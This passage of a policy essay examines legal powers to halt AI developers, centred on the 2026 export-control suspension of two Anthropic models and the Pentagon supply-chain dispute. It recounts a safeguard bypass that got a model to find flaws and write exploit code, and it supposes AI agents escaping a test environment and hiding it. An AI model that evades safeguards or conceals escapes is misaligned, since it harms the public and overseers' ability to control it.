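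China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, let officials act both before and after a service's release. A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the fault, or if the violation is serious. The measures also prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power, so they protect the ruling order much more explicitly than American or European law does.

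The Chinese measures don't cover organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. That exempts much internal research, but the Cybersecurity Law and other security statutes still give officials wide powers over companies. A developer is also unlikely to get an independent court to overturn a decision the leadership considers important.

### Which actions have a legal basis?

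| Action | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Voluntary review; export controls for foreign users, on disputed grounds | The Commission can restrict availability, though its power before a first release is less clear | Emergency regulations only | Clear for services offered to the public |
| Suspend access | Export controls for foreign users, on disputed grounds | Clear | Emergency regulations only | Clear for services offered to the public |
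| Halt training | No clear power | No clear power under the AI Act | Emergency regulations only | No specific power in the generative AI measures |
| Order a developer to cease work | No general power | None under the AI Act | Emergency regulations only | Possible penalty for serious legal violations |
| Take over a developer | No general power | None under the AI Act | Temporary requisition in an emergency | Possible under defence mobilisation law |

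The American government's clearest power is over the transfer of model weights to foreigners, once the Commerce Department has properly placed those weights under export controls. It has no clear power to suspend a domestic model for American users, and an order to stop work would be even harder to justify legally. State attorneys general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but a developer that created a danger by accident could argue that it had not abused them.

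American law therefore gives the government the least power during training and internal testing, when it might most need to act. Criminal investigators could intervene in a plot, and the president might invoke the Communications Act of 1934 in an emergency, but neither power is suited to stopping a company that sincerely but wrongly believes it can control its next model.

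## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, and by that night none of the company's customers could use either model. The controls lasted 18 days. The government has published little of the evidence behind them, and the two sides disagree about several of the main facts.

### From Mythos to the shutdown

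The dispute began with Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the sharing programme, Project Glasswing, started in April with 12 American companies, which used the model to find flaws in their own software before hackers did. The government later approved a list of 111 organisations. According to *The Washington Post*, Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. But officials trusted Anthropic less afterwards, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before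 the next models came out.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards because it was for the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

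Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy happened to mention the problem in a call about something else, but *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who says Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

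Senior officials met the next morning and then held three calls with Amodei. He argued that the bypass was too specific to be very dangerous, but they disagreed. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m.

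Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg (2026), which had its own copy, found that he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter's wording and legal grounds are public because Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review.

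### Two accounts of the bypass

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the government's account, which the White House adviser David Sacks posted on X that weekend. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. In another passage, which Rozenshtein quotes, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

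Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes the bypass sound almost trivial. It reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, according to the report. Every model it tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

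Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a lot to gain from the result. But it named the models, so officials with access to Amazon's report could have repeated the tests and published their own results. Perez noted in October that the government had disclosed no specific national-security finding.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). Both statements could be true if the approval came before the launch and the request for a pause came after Amazon's warning.

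The accounts of the calls are harder to reconcile, and no public record of the calls settles the matter. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, quotes an official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue, and a source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had only 90 minutes to pull the model.

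The least certain claim is that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one source for this. Anthropic says the White House did not raise these suspicions in their conversations. A well-founded suspicion would be a much better reason for the order than a jailbreak that exposed minor flaws, but the evidence is not public.

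### The staged return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider such safeguards impossible for any current model, so Fable might never have returned if officials had held to the demand.

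Instead, the government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list without a licence, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Mayer Brown notes that the licence exemption also covered the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed organisations.

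Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

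### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI told the government who the partners were. Quartz (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluated the model, while OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on July 9.

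| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of action | Order, with a threat of criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Who was affected | Every customer, American or foreign | Everyone outside a small group of partners |
| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |

The delay depended on voluntary agreements between OpenAI and the government, so it avoided the legal dispute over the order. But OpenAI agreed to the delay two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, which probably made the request harder to refuse.

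### A model, a release or a developer?

Legally, the order restricted only the transfer of two models to foreigners, but in practice it reversed a release. Anthropic could still sell its older models, so the order fell far short of shutting the company down.

The jailbreak alone does not easily explain why the order included Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past and went only to trusted partners. Restricting it makes more sense if officials distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners, as they had some reason to after the dispute over the Korean company. The staged return supports this explanation. Mythos 5, though the more dangerous version, came back first, for organisations on a list the government had approved.

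Some officials also spoke as if the developer itself was the problem. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the warning had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that was the concern, suspending two models was a poor remedy, because a reckless company could be just as careless with its next model. Inspections or a duty to report jailbreaks would have addressed it more directly.

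### A threat to institutions or to public safety?

A model that helps hackers can endanger the public, the state or both, depending on what the hackers attack. Bessent led the government's response to Mythos largely because such attacks could threaten the global financial system. Lutnick's letter concerned foreign military intelligence. Both are serious national security concerns, but neither official explained how Fable could disable an institution such as the courts or the armed forces.

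The official who spoke to Axios on June 12 came closer to an argument about protecting the state, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is a fairly good reason for a temporary stop, because the official identified what needed protection and when the stop could end. However, the controls ended after Anthropic built a new filter, and Fortune reports that Lutnick publicly explained lifting them by referring to the government's work with Anthropic on Fable.

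### The trigger and the standard of proof

Officials gave three kinds of trigger for the order: a failed safeguard (the jailbreak), non-cooperation (Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix it) and measured capability. Nolan reports that an official defended the focus on Anthropic by saying that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's ability.

The jailbreak was weak evidence on its own, because every leading model has similar faults. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

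Non-cooperation is a stronger reason for the order if the officials' version of the calls is correct. A Lawfare article that has few complaints about Fable's safeguards says that when officials raised their concerns, Anthropic "blew them off". Even a developer that is right about a flaw owes the government a serious answer, but if Anthropic had only 90 minutes, it had little time to give one.

The government hasn't said how much evidence it required. In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the order, the technical evaluations behind it and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether Anthropic got a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

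Kessler, the export bureau's head, gave a partial answer in July, when he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reports. When a member asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic, however, says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since very strong safeguards may still be too weak for what a model can do. But if Anthropic has reported CAISI's view correctly, the government should explain why it acted against models whose safeguards its own testers rated so highly.

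Cai and Haslett report that officials also had the NSA look at Amazon's findings and felt that they had "proof". This was better than relying on Amazon's word alone, although the NSA had only about a day. Amazon's warning was more credible than a competitor's would have been, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the government acted.

### Were comparable models treated alike?

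Officials compared the models' overall hacking ability, and Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5 was the strongest by that measure. But Anthropic looked at what the bypass had unlocked, which it says much weaker models could also do.

Anthropic's comparison is more relevant to this jailbreak. If a criminal could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, taking Fable away would prevent almost none of the expected harm, so it would not be justified even if the underlying model were very dangerous. The government's comparison would matter more if the bypass was a step towards a universal jailbreak, which could have given hackers all of Mythos 5's capabilities. Officials may have feared this, but they have published no evidence that the technique could be extended.

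The treatment of GPT-5.6 suggests some consistency, because the government restricted that model to selected partners too. But OpenAI received a request, not an order with threats of prosecution like the one Anthropic received. Timing explains part of the difference, since OpenAI could delay a launch while Anthropic would have had to withdraw a product. The government did not restrict GPT-5.5, which was already on the market.

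### Rozenshtein and the critics

Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order, thought its legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. In his view, export controls fit the model's weights best, but a control on the weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix the problem. To justify cutting off all foreign users, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. So even on his view of the law, the order depended on evidence the public had not seen. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more skeptical of the legal basis, telling Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

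Dean Ball called the order "simply cartoonish" and said he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national security hawkishness. The administration denied any link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) objects that the order came before the government could have set up the classified testing that Trump had ordered ten days earlier.

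Nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that they were mainly concerned it would discourage American companies from building tools that help defenders find and fix flaws. This objection is strong because the ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders. A filter that blocks every request to look for a software flaw also stops people from repairing their own programs.

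Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that developers would become less open with the government. The case gives them some reason to do so. Amazon reported a fault in a product it had helped fund, and the government's response threatened the value of Amazon's investment. Another company might report a jailbreak only to the developer, or to no one.

### Speed, cost and the way back

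The government acted quickly. The shutdown came less than two days after Jassy spoke with Bessent, and that speed would have been valuable if hackers had been about to use the jailbreak. But reversing the order took 18 days, even though both sides wanted a quick settlement. An order that expired after three or four days unless officials confirmed the danger would have been just as fast, and a mistaken one would have done much less harm.

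Nobody has published an estimate of the order's total cost. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that the order also undermined the administration's programme for selling American AI to allies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such restrictions may push other countries towards models with published weights, many of them Chinese.

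Much of the damage came from using export law, which was poorly suited to the problem. The government complained about hacking, but the order also cut off lawyers, students and biologists, including Americans, even though it was aimed at foreigners. Officials could have asked Anthropic to send all security-related requests to a weaker model while it worked on the fault. This would still have hurt defenders, but most other customers could have kept using Fable.

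Perez sees some merit in how the order ended, because Anthropic regained access in steps that depended on evidence. He says current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely omit this stage. But Anthropic didn't know in advance what evidence would be enough, and the final terms went well beyond fixing the jailbreak. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government testing and research. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to detect and address security problems proactively.

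Some of these promises are sensible, and Anthropic had offered similar cooperation before. But a company whose main product is offline is in a weak position to refuse. Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much vaguer goal than blocking a hacking technique. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, treats the settlement as unfinished. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process.

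Anthropic has proposed a way to make the next such decision less arbitrary. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first point. A shared scale would have made both sides say which of these points they disagreed about in June, though it would not have settled the dispute, because officials might have scored the bypass differently. The companies are writing the scale for their own products, so a government using it to decide whether to stop a model would need its own testers to do the scoring and its own threshold for taking a model offline.

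## When the government itself is the danger

A power to stop AI developers could damage the institutions it exists to protect. Officials could use it to punish a developer that criticises them, or to close one company so that a politically friendly rival gets its customers. They could also threaten a shutdown to get a developer's models on their own terms. They would justify all of this as national security and could keep much of the evidence secret.

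This objection would matter even if AI developers were as dangerous as their critics fear, because the people running the government might be more dangerous. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups lists heads of state among the most likely plotters. A head of state already commands the armed forces and could use a stop order against an AI developer that refused to take part in a coup.

### The constitutional order and the people in office

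The constitutional order is the set of rules and institutions through which a country governs itself and replaces its rulers. The government of the day is the people who currently hold office. An armed coup against an elected president threatens both. A scandal, a hostile newspaper or a lost election threatens only the people in office, and the constitutional order exists partly so that voters can remove them. The state's duty to protect the constitutional order therefore gives officials no right to protect their own jobs.

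Suppose a president asks five AI developers to help search citizens' messages, location records and bank payments for signs of disloyalty. Four agree. The fifth refuses, and the president orders it to stop all its work on the grounds that the work endangers national security.

The president would find it hard to name an institution that the fifth developer endangers. Elections, the courts and the army can all work without its help, and the president still has the other four developers. The halt itself would do the damage, by deterring the others from refusing the next request and by helping the president watch the people who might win the next election.

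The case is harder if the surveillance is lawful. Suppose judges have issued warrants, the legislature has approved the programme and the targets are planning to storm parliament. The developer's refusal makes the constitutional order harder to defend, and people may reasonably blame the company for refusing. But halting the developer would not help anyone find the plotters, so a halt would be useful mainly as a threat to make the developer give in.

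The developer that refuses could itself be dangerous. Perhaps its agents have twice escaped from a test environment, and it hid the second escape. An order to halt might then be right even if the president had a bad motive. A fair way to judge the order is to ask whether the president would have issued it against one of the four obliging developers if it had the same record. If one of them has a worse record and is still operating, the order looks like punishment for refusing. The comparison requires evidence about all five companies, which a court is unlikely to have unless a law makes someone collect it.

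### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the US government came fairly close to this situation when it used a national security power against Anthropic after a dispute about surveillance and weapons, though it did not halt the company's work.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the terms of use for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

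In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national defence and the second implied that it was essential.

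Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal decision on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

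The Pentagon relied on two laws with similar wording. One, from 2010, covers the military's most sensitive computer systems. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in that court and one in California.

### A finding of retaliation

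In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment.

Much of her evidence came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he announced the designation. Michael had said in a four-page memo justifying it that the risk increased when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern about them.

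Michael also warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government did not dispute this, but its lawyers argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so their argument rested only on the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic.

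The 2010 law concerns sabotage by "an adversary". Lin read it as a rule about secret interference, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that "an IT vendor does not become a potential adversary" by insisting stubbornly on its terms.

She found that officials had skipped most of the law's safeguards too:

- Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He stated this conclusion, but the government's files contain no discussion of any alternative.
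- He had to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered. He sent them six identical letters that did not mention any.
- The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to assess the risk. Michael did it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

Anthropic also had no chance to respond before the decision, which in Lin's view violated its right to due process. Given the chance, the company could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude.

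The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with the company. At the hearing, Lin asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

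### The appeals court disagrees

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had recently been a dispute about whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure the model would work when needed.

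The wording of the 2018 act probably helped the government. The act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use, so a well-meaning supplier can fit that description more easily than the one in the 2010 law.

On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. The act lets an agency delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

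Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the designation harmed the company, but he saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract. Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic finally rejected a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the act did not authorise the designation, so she did not decide the free speech question.

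The events of February give some support to both readings. Katsas is right that Anthropic had advocated publicly for years without suffering for it. But it had also kept its restrictions without suffering for them until the Pentagon asked it to remove them. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract, which supports the appeals court's reading. Lin pointed out that newspapers were already covering the dispute by then. Her best evidence is still Michael's memo, in which he listed the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons it had become a greater risk.

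The government has a serious point about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. He wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, and filed the only outside brief on the government's side. But he agrees with Lin that national security must not become "a phrase that ends judicial review", and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

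An army can replace software it can't depend on. Keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems, including those that contractors build for it, goes little further than that. Reliability is a much weaker reason to make a contractor stop using Claude for unrelated civilian work, or to make the National Endowment for the Arts stop using it at all.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to other developers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every frontier model, so if they are enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon can exclude any developer it distrusts.

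CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and expects it to leave contractors less certain of their position. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers compete with it and stood to gain from its exclusion.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for important parts of its interpretation, while Congress's own statements suggest that it had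 different threats in mind.

The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act. Lin had ruled against both the designation under the 2010 law and the government-wide ban, and the appeals ruling did not decide whether either was legal.

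### Export controls as a threat

In October Michael, who had joined Trump's task force on AI, went further and vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools to check AI companies that did not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

Whether this is alarming depends on what Michael meant by cooperation. Officials have good reason to act against a developer that keeps out inspectors, but not against one that refuses to help with surveillance. Michael had spent the winter trying to get Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons, so other developers could reasonably fear that he meant helping with surveillance as well as admitting inspectors.

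Export controls are also a much stronger threat than the loss of Pentagon contracts. The government can take a model away from every customer with one letter, as the June order against Fable and Mythos showed, and a developer has few ways to challenge such an order in court.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s, considers such controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse", and especially suspect when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards. EFF notes that the government restricted Anthropic's models while letting other developers with similar hacking tools use a voluntary review. It argues that the public lost whether the June order was another punishment or a misguided security measure.

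EFF is less convincing when it suggests that Mythos was at most a modest improvement on existing technology, because both Anthropic and the government considered Mythos the strongest model at hacking. But EFF mainly demands that rules be "rational and evenhanded", and it accepts that the real risks of advanced AI may justify limited regulation.

The libertarian Cato Institute has a similar complaint. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) observes that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies, while the government's power to punish those companies has few clear limits. He considers such limits equally urgent, because without them officials can endanger constitutionally protected speech.

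### A review agency with limited powers

Officials have already acted against developers without a law made for the purpose, by stretching laws about exports and purchasing. Responding to these abuses by refusing to give the government any new power to stop developers would leave officials with those older laws, which contain few limits suited to AI. It would also leave the public exposed if a developer lost control of a dangerous system.

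The alternative is a narrow power with strict conditions. Rasser (2026) makes the most detailed proposal in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, published by War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy. Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency and, separately, a legal power to act on its findings. If Congress created only the agency, the government would resort to unsuitable emergency laws to act on those findings. Officials who had the power but no agency could restrict a model without a reliable technical finding.

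The agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release, alongside the developer's own testing. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency could begin a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would then have to confirm the finding, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and courts could review the result.

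The response would depend on the danger:

- for a narrow jailbreak, a fix and closer monitoring;
- for a model that moderately helps people misuse it, release on conditions, to fewer users and with better records;
- for a high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass, temporary restrictions until the developer reduces the danger;
- for an acute threat to national security, an emergency order and a classified review.

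Three days is very little time to examine a frontier model. Rasser replies that the agency would already have results from its earlier review and would only need to check one specific claim against them. This is plausible for a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported, but less so for a claim that a model has a hidden loyalty, which could take months to confirm.

Rasser would build the agency from CAISI, which has only about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. An adequate version might cost $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter. The commerce secretary can now dismiss CAISI's leaders at will, so the law would give them fixed, staggered terms. Congress would fund the agency directly instead of charging companies fees, and staff would have to wait before taking jobs in the industry.

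Critics expect the companies or the president to capture any such agency. Rasser answers that the existing system is already open to capture, because decisions like the June shutdown can depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number".

### Which abuses would the safeguards have prevented?

Rasser's proposal contains most of the safeguards people suggest for a stop power. The table shows how they apply to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and to the June export order.

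| Safeguard | What it would probably have prevented | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | The reported demand in June for safeguards that nobody could bypass | A standard vague enough for officials to fit to any company |
| Independent technical finding | The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | A decision based on distrust, with no technical claim to test |
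| Prompt judicial review | The ban on contractors, which Lin suspended within a month | An order that judges leave in force because they defer to the military |
| Automatic expiry | A permanent designation | Harm in the first days, and repeated renewals |
| Reasons given to the legislature | Little, since Congress did not follow up Hegseth's letters | Any abuse that the majority in Congress supports |
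| Equal treatment of rivals | Restricting one developer for a fault that all of them share | A general rule that only one developer refuses to follow |

Several of these safeguards were already in the 2010 law. Hegseth had to consider milder measures, get an assessment from an official outside the negotiations and explain himself to Congress. He met these requirements only formally or not at all, and the designation still took effect. The safeguards made a difference only because a judge later read the files. It would be safer to write the conditions into the order itself, so that no company had to obey until an independent evaluator had signed the finding and Congress had received the full reasons.

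The main weakness of judicial review is that it is slow. Lin took 17 days to suspend the measures. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing, and did not decide the case until more than six months after Anthropic filed it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. A developer stopped under the AI Kill Switch Act would also have to petition the D.C. Circuit.

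A developer may also decide not to sue a government it depends on. Rasser notes that the first lawsuit against the June order came from a customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech. Requiring officials to go to court themselves within a few days would solve this problem, because the order would end unless they persuaded a judge.

An expiry date is useful only if it comes soon. Under Rasser's timetable, a mistaken emergency order could last about 30 days before the agency had to justify it in writing, which is longer than the June controls lasted. The developer would probably suffer less, since a narrow jailbreak would require only a fix and monitoring. But even a brief order can do lasting damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the supply-chain designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food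 and Drug Administration.

Equal treatment is hard to guarantee, because a rule that applies to every developer can still be used against one. In January 2026 Hegseth had ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use, so formally he applied the same rule to everyone. A president could likewise require every developer to help with surveillance, then halt the one that refused. The law would therefore also have to bar the government from treating a refusal to supply a service as evidence of danger or as grounds for a stop order. The government could still buy the service from another developer.

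None of this would help much if officials could keep using the older laws. Rasser's agency would have had no say in the Pentagon's designation, because that was formally a purchasing decision. Even if the agency had cleared Fable in June, the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to suspend a model on security grounds, with a narrow exception for sending weights abroad. A president who then used export law to get around the procedure would be acting against the will of Congress, which is when the courts allow presidents the least power.

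### If the president is the plotter

Fixed terms may not make an agency independent of the president. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep dismissed members of two workplace-dispute boards out of office while they challenged their dismissal, although Congress had limited the president's power to remove them. A president who could replace the agency's leaders could probably get the technical finding he wanted. So it is important to have several evaluators whom the president does not appoint, and to let the developer and the court see their raw results.

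The executive might also fail to use the power when it should. Suppose a developer is secretly building military systems that obey the president personally. This is one of the most serious threats AI could pose to the constitutional order, and the president would be the person least likely to stop it. But under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order, and the president can dismiss the secretary.

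Congress could reduce this danger by letting others ask a court for a stop order, such as the review agency or a congressional committee if members of both parties agreed. A judge would still have to examine the evidence before anyone could stop a developer. Employees who reported a hidden loyalty would need legal protection and somewhere outside the executive to take their evidence.

Enforcing such an order would be difficult, because federal police and prosecutors answer to the president. The court could address its order to the developer's engineers and to the companies that run its data centres, and fine them if they kept the system running. The president might tell them to ignore it. Whether the system stopped would then depend on whether the engineers and companies obeyed the court or the president. The outcome of the Soviet coup in August 1991 also depended on whom people chose to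 obey.

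## Whether a stop order would work

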